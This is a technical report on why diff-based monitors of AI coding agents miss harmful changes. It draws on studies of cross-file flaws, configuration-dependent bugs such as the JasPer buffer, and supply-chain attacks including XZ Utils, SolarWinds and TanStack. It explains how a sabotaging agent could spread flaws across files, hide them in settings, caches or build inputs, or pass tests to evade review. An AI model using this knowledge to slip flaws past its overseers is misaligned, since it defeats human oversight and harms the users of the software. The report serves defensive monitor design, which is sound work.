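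All three studies found that the code that determines whether a function is vulnerable is more often in the functions it calls than in the functions that call it. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, 60% was in called functions and 19% in callers, and the rest was in types, constants and other data. A diff usually names the functions that the new code calls, so a reviewer who can open files can look them up. Changes to what a function guarantees its callers are harder to review, because the diff doesn't name the callers.

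The best count of vulnerabilities that cross files, rather than functions, comes from Snyk, a company that sells code scanners. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) describes the company's benchmark of 108 vulnerabilities, of which 62 involve data that crosses from one file to another and 46 stay within a file. An agent running on Claude Opus 5, with access to the code, found 53 of the 62 (85%) and 32 of the 46 (70%). It did worse within single files mainly because its instructions excluded or restricted some types of flaw. Apparently, a strong model that could open the files had little trouble following data between them. The exception was cross-site scripting that ran from server code to a browser page, where the agent found 2 of 5.

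### Access control in AI-built applications

Theori, a security firm, tested how coding agents handle these rules as an application grows. Its report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, covers 28 applications from 2026. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small applications from scratch. Each was either a link shortener based on a careful specification or a message board based on a casual request. The last application was Gnuboard7, a large existing content-management system that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Theori scanned each application once with its own product, Xint, then checked the findings and kept 434.

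Access-control flaws made up 22 of the 196 findings in the small applications (11%) and 66 of the 238 in the large one (28%). The small applications generally stopped users from editing each other's posts, but in the large one, someone who managed one message board could edit a different board. Theori hypothesizes that an ownership check is local and easy, but a rule that applies at hundreds of entry points gets missed at a few of them. Andrew Wesie, the firm's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security, in *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, that the kinds of flaw that models now handle well are also simpler and need less context to find and fix.

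These percentages are shares of findings, so they also depend on how many other flaws there were. Missing limits on the use of computing resources accounted for 71 findings in the small applications but 22 in the large one. Without those findings, the access-control share rises from 18% in the small applications to 31% in the large one, a smaller but still clear increase. Cross-site scripting and similar flaws grew faster, from 3 findings to 32, so unguarded data routes may also become more common as applications get larger.

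The large application also differed in ways other than size. It was a single case, it used different technology, and an AI had rewritten it rather than building it from nothing. The rewrite was meant to make the flaws reflect the AI's reasoning instead of old quirks, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. Some old design decisions may still have survived. Theori's report is also inconsistent about how the 434 findings were checked. One page describes them as proven exploitable, but the list of caveats describes them as verified against the code without live attacks.

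DryRun Security, which also sells a code scanner, used its product to scan individual pull requests from three AI coding agents, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that each agent built a family allergy tracker and a browser racing game, and that the scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests.

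Two of the findings are especially clear cases of a missing rule. Every codebase contained code for rate limiting, which caps how many requests a visitor can make, but no agent had connected it to the application. In the game, all three agents correctly wrote a login check for ordinary web requests, but none applied it to WebSockets, the connections that stay open during play. A reviewer who read only the pull request that added the login check would have found sound code, because the flaw was the absence of code applying that check to WebSockets.

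Neither firm compared the agents with human programmers, so the results don't show that AI code is worse. Both firms also benefit when scans find many problems. The evidence of unconnected checks is still persuasive, because anyone with the code can confirm whether anything calls a function.

### Accidental flaws as evidence about deliberate ones

Nobody asked the agents in these tests to insert vulnerabilities, and nothing suggests that they meant to. Most, and perhaps all, of the flaws in the C and C++ collections are also accidental, but a monitor that guards against sabotage has to catch flaws that an agent inserts on purpose.

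Accidental flaws show what kinds of sabotage a codebase allows. If well-meaning agents leave a login check unconnected and ordinary development doesn't reveal it, a hostile agent could leave the same gap on purpose. The monitor would receive the same diff in both cases, so it would miss the flaw whether or not it was deliberate, and the code needs fixing either way.

Deliberately introduced bugs are a poor guide to how often each kind of flaw would occur by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in two ways. When they told it to introduce a bug, its changes touched 1.3 files on average and added about 12 lines. When they asked it for a new feature and kept only the attempts that broke something, the changes touched 4.2 files on average and added about 416 lines. The deliberate bugs were also less varied. Claude Sonnet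 4 repaired 55% of them and 41% of the accidental ones, although GPT-4o did slightly worse on the deliberate bugs.

The study doesn't show that sabotage tends to stay in one file. The accidental bugs came with whole features, which naturally touch more files, and the number of files in a change doesn't show where the parts of the flaw are. Every bug in the study also had to make a test fail. A saboteur would want the tests to pass, so it would have a reason this agent lacked to spread a flaw across files.

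Average recall can also mislead when an agent chooses which kind of flaw to write. If a monitor caught 90% of flaws contained in one function and 20% of those that span several (both invented figures), its recall would be 73% on the mix in the VulTrigger study, but 20% against an agent that always chose the second kind. A real agent might not know which kind the monitor misses, and might fail to build a working flaw across several files, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Testers can narrow the range by measuring recall separately for unguarded data, changed promises and missing rules, using deliberately planted flaws that pass the project's tests.

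## Flaws that depend on configuration

A reviewer who has read every line of a program may still not know what the program will do, because settings decide part of it. Suppose the online shop signs its login cookies, the small files that keep customers logged in, and an agent adds this line to fetch the signing key:

`key = os.environ.get("COOKIE_KEY", "dev-key")`

The line reads `COOKIE_KEY`, an environment variable, which is a value that the hosting system passes to a program when it starts. If the variable isn't set, the program signs cookies with `dev-key`, which is convenient on a developer's laptop. The line is safe in production, the installation that customers use, if `COOKIE_KEY` is set to a private key there, but the diff doesn't show whether it is. If the variable is unset, anyone who knows the default can forge a cookie and log in as any customer.

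Other kinds of setting can make the same difference:

| Setting | What it controls | Harmless when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile-time option | Which code goes into the built program | The released build leaves out a debugging page | The released build includes it |
| Feature flag | Whether part of a running program is on | An unfinished refund page is off | Someone turns it on for all customers |
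| Access permission | What an account may read or change | Only the shop's server can read the invoice folder | Anyone on the internet can |
| Workflow permission | What an automated job may do | A job that tests outsiders' code can only read the repository | The job can also change the repository or read its passwords |

Workflow files specify which jobs a code-hosting service runs when someone proposes or merges a change. A job that tests a pull request runs the proposed code, so the code can do whatever the job is allowed to do. GitHub normally restricts jobs started by outsiders' pull requests, but a workflow file can specify a different trigger that lifts the restriction. If the file doesn't list the job's permissions, the job gets a default that the repository's owners chose on a settings page, and no file in the repository records it. Repositories may also contain instruction files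 for coding agents, and a change to one of these can affect the code that agents write later.

### The JasPer buffer

JasPer is an open-source library for JPEG 2000 images. While decoding an image, it needs temporary memory for half of each row. Until a repair in 2015, the function for this had two ways of reserving the memory. In simplified form, they looked like this:

```c
#ifdef HAVE_VLA
    number buffer[half_row_length];
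#else
    number buffer[FIXED_LENGTH];
#endif
```

`HAVE_VLA` is a macro, a name that the build can define, and whether it is defined determines which of the two `buffer` lines the compiler receives. If it is undefined, the function reserves a fixed amount of memory. For longer rows, it allocates more from the heap, the program's general supply of memory, and stops the program if the allocation fails.

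If the macro is defined, the function takes all the memory it needs from the stack, a limited region for temporary data, and the image file determines how much. In the Red Hat bug report *CVE-2014-8158 jasper* (Kaigorodov, 2015), Tomas Hoger explains that such an allocation has no real error check, so a malformed image can place the buffer outside the stack. The program then usually crashes, but the buffer could also overlap memory used for something else and corrupt it. Hoger thought that to do more than crash the program, an attacker would have to win a race against another thread or a signal handler.

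Someone can build the vulnerable version of JasPer without choosing to. JasPer's build script tests whether the compiler supports variable-length arrays (VLAs) and apparently defines `HAVE_VLA` if it does, so two people could build the same source code with different compilers and get one vulnerable program and one safe one.

Risse and colleagues, whose sample includes this flaw, say it appears when `HAVE_VLA` is *not* defined. But the patch that CentOS distributes deletes the image-sized buffer and keeps the fixed one with its fallback, which means the flaw appears when the macro is defined. If security researchers studying the repair could get the condition backwards, a monitor that sees only a change to the macro could easily make the same mistake.

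Red Hat's engineers also considered leaving the C code alone and changing the build so that it no longer defined `HAVE_VLA`. Hoger agreed that this would work equally well, because nothing else in JasPer used the macro, but noted that deleting the code made it less likely that someone would re-enable it by accident. The build fix would have left the dangerous line in the repository, and a later diff to the build script could have re-enabled it without showing any of the C code.

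### How often settings matter

The public description of the JasPer flaw, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2014-8158* (2015), lists the affected versions but doesn't mention the macro. Public descriptions normally omit such details. *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (Paixão, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that identifies from a security patch which compile-time options a build needs in order to contain the repaired code. The tool was run on 1,192 patches for the Linux kernel, 289 for the video software FFmpeg and 100 for the programming language PHP. Only a small fraction of the flaws affected every build. The conditions for including the repaired code involved an average of 1.84 options for Linux, 3.23 for FFmpeg and 1.04 for PHP, and the public descriptions named only about 1% of the options.

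One example, CVE-2015-1421, has the highest possible severity score. But the vulnerable code is present only in Linux kernels built with support for SCTP, a network protocol that the usual default configurations leave out.

In *Inferring 1-Minimal Trigger Configurations for Assessing Linux Kernel CVE Triggerability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran programs that can trigger 66 known Linux flaws. With the default settings, the programs triggered 34 of the flaws. The other 32 needed extra options: 17 needed one, 11 needed two, 3 needed three and 1 needed four.

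These figures probably overstate how much configuration matters to a reviewer. A memory error in a driver affects only kernels that include the driver, but a reviewer can object to the error without knowing which kernels those are. In the sample that Risse and colleagues labelled, only 11 of 151 verdicts (7%) depended on global variables, macros or the machine that ran the program. That share is a closer measure of how often a monitor needs to know the configuration, at least for C code. It is a poor guide to web services, where many settings take effect only when the program starts or while it is running.

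Even a reviewer who has the configuration file can misread it, because Linux's configuration tool silently switches off options whose prerequisites are missing. Wei and colleagues wrote configuration files containing the options that each of 88 flaws needed, and in 33 cases the tool dropped at least one of them. It could also drop a protective option, so a reviewer should check the configuration the tool produced as well as the one someone wrote.

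Settings in different programs can also conflict. *Analyzing Configuration Dependencies of File Systems* (2025) examined bug fixes in file systems and the tools that manage them, and found that some settings are valid only with certain settings in another component. Checking each component's settings separately would miss these conflicts.

### Too many combinations to test

Twenty on/off options give 1,048,576 possible configurations, and each further option doubles the number. Linux had 16,490 options in 2015. Testing every configuration is infeasible, but most failures require only a few conditions to coincide.

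Richard Kuhn and others at NIST, the US standards institute, have collected evidence since about 2001 that some failures occur only under particular combinations of conditions. They began with 15 years of recall data on medical devices. Kuhn's talk *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the medical device failures involved one to four interacting variables, and later work on thousands of failure reports found none that involved more than six.

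If failures involve only a few options, testers can cover every small combination of settings instead of testing every full configuration. Twenty on/off options form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, or 760 in all. A single configuration covers 190 of these at once, so testers need only a small number of configurations to cover them all.

Eight configurations are enough to test any two of the 20 options in all four on/off combinations. Every option is off in the first configuration, which covers the case where both are off. Each option is on in exactly four of the other seven, and no two options have the same four. (There are 35 ways to choose four from seven, which is enough for 20 options.) Any two options are both on in at least one configuration, because two sets of four chosen from seven must overlap. Since the two sets are the same size but differ, each option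 is also on in some configuration where the other is off.

Testing pairs of conditions can miss a failure that needs three. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that earlier investigations found pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out that testing all combinations of *n* variables is effectively exhaustive only if no fault needs more than *n* variables and each variable has a small set of values. Their variables also include ordinary inputs, such as flow rate, so the evidence about settings is indirect.

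Bugs that occur only in some configurations provide more direct evidence. *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski, 2014) analysed bugs of this kind that developers had already fixed. In 30 of the 42, at least one of the configuration options involved came from a different part of the kernel than the bug. *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) extended the collection to 98 by adding bugs from the Apache web server, the BusyBox tools and the Marlin firmware for 3D printers. Fifty-seven of the 98 depended on two or more options, and 22 depended on three or more.

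A common shortcut is to build the program with as many options on as possible, which would have exposed 49 of the 98 bugs. It misses bugs that need an option to be off, such as a buffer overflow in Linux that occurs only without support for plugging in devices while the system is running. Abal and colleagues suggest starting from the fullest configuration and making one build for each option, with only that option off, which would have exposed 94. *Configuration-dependent Fault Localization* (2019) describes a Linux bug that this method would catch. The kernel reads past the end of an array when four particular options are on and a fifth is off, so the bug does not appear in the build with everything on.

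For Linux, the method could take up to 16,490 builds. Wei and colleagues measured an average rebuild time of 91 seconds, so one server would need about 17 days to run them all, and longer for fuller configurations. That is too slow for every pull request but possible for a release.

Abal and colleagues chose their bugs for variety and warn against drawing statistical conclusions from them. Developers had already found and fixed every one, so flaws in configurations that nobody tries are probably underrepresented. Of the 98 bugs, 42 were mistakes that a compiler reports as soon as someone builds an affected configuration. Vulnerabilities are often harder to expose. A version of JasPer with the dangerous buffer handles ordinary images normally, so a tester would need a malformed image as well as the affected setting.

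A company that runs a single production configuration can avoid most of this work by testing that one, but the reviewer then has to know what that configuration is.

### A change that is correct for the test server

Suppose the shop's customers log in through a link sent by email. The test server can't send email, so the automated tests keep failing. An agent fixes this by adding one line to `config/test.yaml`:

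```diff
+allow_test_login: true
```

The program already has a setting that lets a script log in as any customer by giving a customer number. The test server uses invented customers, and only staff can reach it. The change does what the task asked for, and the tests now pass.

A reviewer can't judge whether the change is safe without knowing whether production also loads `config/test.yaml`. Many programs read several configuration files in order, with later values replacing earlier ones, and production may load a file despite the word "test" in its name. If production loads this file and nothing resets the value, anyone can log in as any customer.

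The reviewer also has to know what the two servers share. If both sign cookies with the same key and use the same customer numbers, a cookie from the test server also works on the live site. An employee could log in on the test server as customer 500 and then read the real customer 500's invoices on the live site, even if the live site's own settings are correct. If the test server holds a copy of real customer records, the employee could read them there even without a shared key.

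A monitor may be able to answer the first of these questions from the repository, which usually contains the code that loads the configuration. It often can't answer the second. The Twelve-Factor rules advise developers to keep configuration that varies between installations in environment variables, outside the code. Otherwise, everyone who could read the repository would also have the passwords. But this means that a monitor can search every file without finding out whether two servers share a key. Running the program doesn't show this either, because the monitor would normally run it with test settings.

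Two companies could have the same repository but different production settings. A monitor that reads the whole repository therefore has the same kind of limit on recall as one that sees only the diff, though the limit affects a smaller share of harmful changes.

A monitor that can't see the production configuration can report that the change is harmful if production loads `config/test.yaml` or shares a cookie key with the test server, and leave the check to someone with access. A small program could compare the two keys and return only whether they match, so the monitor would never see either key. Wei and colleagues propose a similar approach for Linux, in which their tool lists the options a flaw needs and a vendor compares the list with its production configuration. They caution that a match shows only that the required options are on, and an attacker may still be unable to reach the code.

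Such checks have to run at every deployment as well as at review, because someone can change a production setting later without creating a diff. Developers can also build some of these checks into the program. The shop's software could exit at startup if `COOKIE_KEY` is missing, or if `allow_test_login` is on while the program is connected to the live database. A reviewer could then confirm from the code alone that the program will never run with either misconfiguration. Startup checks would still miss a key shared by two servers, because neither server's settings show which key the other uses.

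## Harm that enters through dependencies and the build

Much of the code running on the shop's servers comes from libraries outside the shop's repository. Even if every server setting is correct, a harmless-looking change can be dangerous because of what a library contains or what happens during the build.

### What a version number stands for

Suppose the shop prints invoices with a library called `invoice-pdf`, and an agent updates it. In simplified form, the diff might look like this:

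```diff
 package.json
-  invoice-pdf 4.1.0
+  invoice-pdf 4.2.0

 package-lock.json
-  invoice-pdf 4.1.0  checksum q8Zk...
+  invoice-pdf 4.2.0  checksum T1mv...
+  font-tables 1.0.3  checksum 9cXe...
```

The second file is a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package the project installs. The package manager, which downloads the packages, computes each checksum from a package's contents, so in practice any change to the contents changes the checksum. `font-tables` is a transitive dependency, a package that the shop didn't ask for but gets because `invoice-pdf` needs it.

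These few lines could bring in thousands of lines of new code, none of which appears in the diff. The checksum in the diff would be different for a harmless version 4.2.0 and a malicious one, but nobody can work out a package's contents from its checksum. The difference helps only a monitor that can download the package or look the checksum up in a list of known malware.

The new code may also run before anyone reviews the change. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a package can include an install script, which runs automatically whenever someone installs the package. An agent often installs a package to try it out, so a malicious script could run on a developer's machine before there is a diff to review. If the agent then decides against the package, it never appears in the diff.

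According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), the security firm Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer first. The estimate comes from a few dozen organisations, which may not be typical.

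A build artefact is any file the build produces, such as a compiled program or an installable package. Users normally install artefacts, not repositories. An artefact depends on the project's source code, but also on the downloaded packages, the build scripts, the compiler, the machine and any files reused from earlier builds. A change to any of these other inputs can alter the shipped program while the reviewed source stays the same.

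### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools used on most Linux systems. In February 2024, a maintainer who went by the name Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor, which was also in version 5.6.1. The backdoor interfered with OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server.

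Jia Tan had been a trusted contributor to xz for some time. By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the repository (Cox 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*).

Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so two more would not have looked odd. A line in a build script activated them, but that line appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that many Linux distributions build from.

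The connection to OpenSSH was in other projects' code. OpenSSH doesn't use the XZ library directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a Linux system's services. A systemd library depends on the XZ library. Someone who knew only the XZ repository would have had no reason to think about remote logins.

Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that the activating code was never in the Git repository and that the planted files are harmless without it. The project considered removing the files from the repository's history by dropping eight commits, but decided against it.

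What a reviewer could have found depended on which files the reviewer examined and how:

| Reviewer | What the reviewer could have found |
|---|---|
| Reads each diff | New test files in a compressed format that a person can't read |
| Searches the repository | The same files, and the fact that no test in version 5.6.0 used them |
| Compares the release archive with the repository | The extra line in the build script, among any other differences |
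| Builds the program from the repository and runs it | A working library without an active backdoor |
| Builds a Debian package from the release archive and runs it | Slow logins and memory errors |

A monitor that could search the repository might have noticed that nothing used the test files. But unused test files are weak evidence of sabotage by a maintainer, and the line that made them dangerous was not in the repository.

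Even a monitor that built the release archive would have got a clean library in an ordinary test environment. The script activated the backdoor only on a common type of Linux system with particular build tools, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format that Red Hat and some other distributions use). Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to hinder investigators.

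Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor through its side effects. He noticed, on a development version of Debian, that logins through OpenSSH were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting problems. A failed login took 0.81 seconds with the new library, compared with 0.30 before. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the fault to XZ itself.

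Version 5.6.1 already included attempts to work around the memory errors, and the person who committed the changes had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. To a reviewer who saw only those diffs, this would have looked like someone responding to a real bug report. By the time Freund published his findings on 29 March, the affected releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

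### Clean source and a compromised program

None of the malicious code in the SolarWinds attack of 2020 was in the repository, whereas most of it was in the XZ case. Intruders installed malware on the machine that built Orion, a network-management product made by the American company SolarWinds. During a build, the malware replaced one source file with an altered copy and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and shipped them as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The security firm FireEye uncovered the attack that December after finding intruders in its own network.

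Reviewing every change to the Orion repository would not have revealed the attack, because the altered file was never committed. The flaw was visible in the finished program and, briefly, on the build machine.

A compiler can also add code that the source doesn't contain. Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how this can happen without leaving evidence in any source code. The C compiler is written in C, so an existing version has to compile each new one.

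In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer adds a new symbol for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11, to a compiler. The programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The resulting compiler recognizes the symbol, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. From then on, each compiler passes the value 11 to the next one it compiles, although the number no longer appears in the source.

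A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login program and produced a version that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he added a second one that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. After one compilation, the programmer could delete both changes from the source, and every later compiler would still contain them.

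The source code of both the login program and the compiler would then be clean, and a reviewer who read every line would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects against untrusted code. He noted that the same argument applies to other programs that handle programs, and to processor microcode.

### TanStack and ChainDrop

TanStack publishes widely used JavaScript libraries. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. Installing one of them ran code that stole passwords and access keys, then tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained.

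TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack to a pull request that nobody merged. A workflow with unsafe permissions automatically ran the proposed code, which altered the repository's build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. The attacker then removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix from another contributor. The release workflow loaded the altered cache, and the malicious code used the workflow's permissions to publish the packages.

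A monitor that passed the unrelated fix would have been right about the code in it. A reviewer with the whole repository could have found the unsafe workflow beforehand, though the mistake was subtle. The workflow's author had tried to isolate the job that ran outsiders' code by giving it read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't stop it from writing to the cache. The malicious files were in the cache, so no search of the repository would have found them. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), developers discussing the attack said many organisations don't realise that workflows share caches.

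OpenAI was among the victims. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that the attack affected two employees' devices and that the malware took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI said the attackers got no customer data.

Outside researchers spotted the malicious packages within about 20 minutes, partly because the malicious code broke TanStack's tests. TanStack judges that a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours.

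The ChainDrop attack began on 4 August 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that they pushed malicious files straight to the main branch and immediately made a release. The malware stole credentials and used them to spread to other maintainers' packages, more than 430 in all. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports over 1,300 compromised package versions.

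The figure of two billion monthly installs covers all versions of the affected packages, not only the malicious ones. Keyv and three related packages account for roughly 1.7 billion of those installs.

Here the malicious files were in the repository, and a monitor that searched it after the attack could have found them. But a monitor that reviews only pull requests would never have received the change, because the attackers didn't open one.

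### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning a dependency means fixing the exact version a project uses. When someone first installs a package, the package manager chooses a version, downloads it and records the version and its checksum in the lock file. Later installs that follow the lock file download the same version and stop if its checksum doesn't match the recorded one. An attacker therefore can't replace the package's contents without causing an error, and a malicious new release doesn't reach the project until someone updates the lock file.

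The last safe version of most affected TanStack packages dated from 15 March 2026. A project that had pinned those versions and installed only from its lock file would not have received the malicious ones from 11 May.

Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious. Anyone who adopted XZ 5.6.0 had a correct checksum for an archive with a backdoor in it. Pinning also doesn't cover files that reach the build by another route. TanStack's repository had a lock file, but its release workflow still ran malicious code from the altered cache. Old versions also accumulate known flaws, so someone eventually has to update them, and the reviewer must again judge a new version number.

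A project can also wait before adopting new releases. A one-week wait would have avoided the TanStack packages, which researchers identified within minutes, but not XZ 5.6.0, which was available for about a month before Freund's report. Waiting delays security fixes, and it works only if somebody else examines or runs the new version in the meantime, as Freund was doing when he found the XZ backdoor.

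TanStack's advisory suggests turning off install scripts as a temporary measure. This prevents harm during installation, but malicious code in a package can still run when the shop's program uses the package.

### Signed build records

A signed build record, or provenance attestation, describes where an artefact came from. The build service records the repository, source version and workflow it used, then signs the record together with the artefact's checksum. Before installing the artefact, a user's software can check the signature and compare the repository with the expected one.

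The XZ attack would have been harder if distributions had accepted only release archives that an independent service had built from the repository. Jia Tan created and signed the malicious archives, so the signatures were genuine and proved only who had made the archives. With independently built archives, the line that activated the backdoor would have had to be in the repository too, where a reviewer could have found it.

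Still, a malicious package can come with an accurate build record. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build security, points out that this can happen when an attacker's code runs inside the build service. Its Build Level 3 standard therefore requires that builds be isolated, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache, read the service's signing keys or affect the environment of a later build. By SLSA's account, the TanStack attack violated all three requirements.

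Isolation would not have stopped the original ChainDrop release. The malicious files were already on the main branch, so an uncompromised build service could correctly record that it had built the package from the official repository. The packages did carry valid build records.

A build record can also name the wrong repository. npm lets maintainers authorise a GitHub repository to publish a package, and until recently it identified the repository only by name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could sometimes register the old name and publish the package from it. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way. Help Net Security reports that a malicious release made this way would have had a valid build record naming the attacker's repository.

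GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October 2026. A package's first successful release now ties its publishing permission to the repository's permanent identity, and unused permissions expire after 48 hours. Bloom said it didn't know whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same artefact, bit for bit. Several people can then build the program on separate machines and compare checksums. If one machine's output differs, something on that machine may have altered the program.

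Developers first have to remove accidental differences between builds. Some builds insert the current time into the program, so two untampered builds a minute apart would not match. A simple test is to build the same source twice and compare the results, though this can miss differences that appear only on another machine.

Comparing the released version of Orion with a second build from a separate, clean machine could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the malware changed a file on the company's build machine. Most customers couldn't have made this comparison because they didn't have Orion's source code.

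Reproducible builds don't help if everyone starts from the same malicious source. Two people who built Debian packages from the XZ release archive could have got identical libraries, both with the backdoor. Comparing the libraries would have been useful only if one person had built from the repository instead. Comparing builds can also miss Thompson's attack, because identical copies of a corrupted compiler can produce identical corrupted programs on every machine.

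### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a way to detect Thompson's attack. The method uses a second compiler to check whether a compiler's executable, the file that runs, matches its source code.

Let *c*(*s*, *K*) be the program that results when compiler *K* compiles source *s*. Suppose *A* is the executable under suspicion, *s*ₐ is its source, and *s*ₚ is the source of its parent, the compiler that produced *A*. The tester also needs a trusted compiler *T*. The test has three steps:

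1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: *B*₁ = *c*(*s*ₚ, *T*).
2. Use the result to compile the source of the suspect compiler: *B*₂ = *c*(*s*ₐ, *B*₁).
3. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

*B*₁ will normally differ from the original parent, because a different compiler produced it. But if both behave as *s*ₚ specifies, they should turn *s*ₐ into identical output. If the original parent secretly added Thompson's code to *A*, *B*₂ will lack that code and the comparison will fail.

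The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The trusted compiler can be nondeterministic or slow, and it can produce code for a different type of processor, as long as it can compile the parent's source. It could even be malicious, as long as its malicious code doesn't affect this test. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the trusted compiler after the attack.

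According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's dissertation includes a formal proof and demonstrations on four compilers. They include GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

A match shows that the source accurately represents the executable, but the source may still be malicious. Wheeler gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. The test typically wouldn't detect something like this, so someone would still have to read the source to find it. The test also doesn't rule out a corrupted processor, and comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

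### When the whole repository is too little context

Let *R* be the repository and *E* everything else that affects the build, including downloaded packages, caches, the build machine and the compiler. The shipped program is *P* = *build*(*R*, *E*). If a monitor reads only *R*, the earlier limit on recall applies to any harm that comes from *E*, as it does to harm from production settings. Giving the monitor tools to run the code doesn't remove the limit if it uses its own clean build environment, because the program it tests may not be the one that ships.

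The risk from a coding agent depends on what it can access. If it can only edit files and open pull requests, it can choose a malicious package or write an unsafe build script, but either leaves some trace in the diff. If it can also write to shared caches, change the build machine or publish releases, it can cause harm that doesn't appear in any diff. A company can prevent much of this harm by building releases on isolated machines that the agent can't access, without reusing files from the agent's builds.

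Dependency updates would still need a different kind of review. For the change from `invoice-pdf` 4.1.0 to 4.2.0, a reviewer could download both packages without running them, compare their contents, and check the new one against the repository it supposedly came from. The same comparison would have revealed a 2.3 MB file of disguised code in the malicious TanStack packages and the extra line in the XZ release archives.

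## Harm completed by a later change

The second shop's `get_invoice`, which returns any invoice to anyone who requests it, may have been harmless when someone wrote it. Suppose an agent added it in March for a nightly accounting script. No customer could reach the function, so it didn't need to check who owned an invoice. In June another agent added the "download invoice" button, which let any customer read every other customer's invoices.

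Call the March change *A* and the June change *B*. *A* left a latent flaw, and *B* met the condition that made it harmful.

In March, a reviewer could at most have warned about future callers, because the vulnerability did not exist yet. It existed by June, but half of it was in code that someone had already approved. The induction argument for reviewing changes one at a time still works, because *B* is a bad addition to a codebase that contains *A*. But the argument depends on *B*'s reviewer to catch the vulnerability, and that reviewer may see only eight lines.

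### Two safe changes that conflict

The shop could end up with the same vulnerability without a latent flaw. Suppose `get_invoice` does check ownership, and two agents start work from the same version. One moves the check out of `get_invoice` and into the two pages that call it. The other adds a third page, which relies on the check inside `get_invoice`. Each change is safe in the version its agent started from. The agents edit different files, so the version-control software merges their changes without reporting a conflict, and the third page then has no ownership check.

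Even a reviewer with the full repository could correctly approve either change if their copy predated both. The company can avoid this by reviewing the second change again after merging the first. That reviewer then has the same task as *B*'s reviewer in June, which is hard but possible.

*Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (Horwitz, Prins and Reps, 1989) gave the first formal account of when such changes interfere. It compares a base program with two variants of it. The variants interfere if, from some starting state, all three programs give different final values to the same variable. The merged program must produce the changed value if only one variant changes a variable's value, and the original value if neither does.

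In their example, the base program adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and gets 55. One variant also divides the sum by 10, for a mean of 5.5. Another adds an extra 1 whenever the running sum is above 5, and gets 63. A program with both edits would compute a mean of 6.3, so it would not preserve the first variant's result.

The algorithm detects this by comparing slices, where a value's slice is the set of statements that can affect it. In the first variant, the slice for the mean contains the original summing loop. In the merged program it also contains the extra addition, so the algorithm reports interference. It compares slices as a cautious substitute because no algorithm can decide in general whether an edit changes a program's behaviour.

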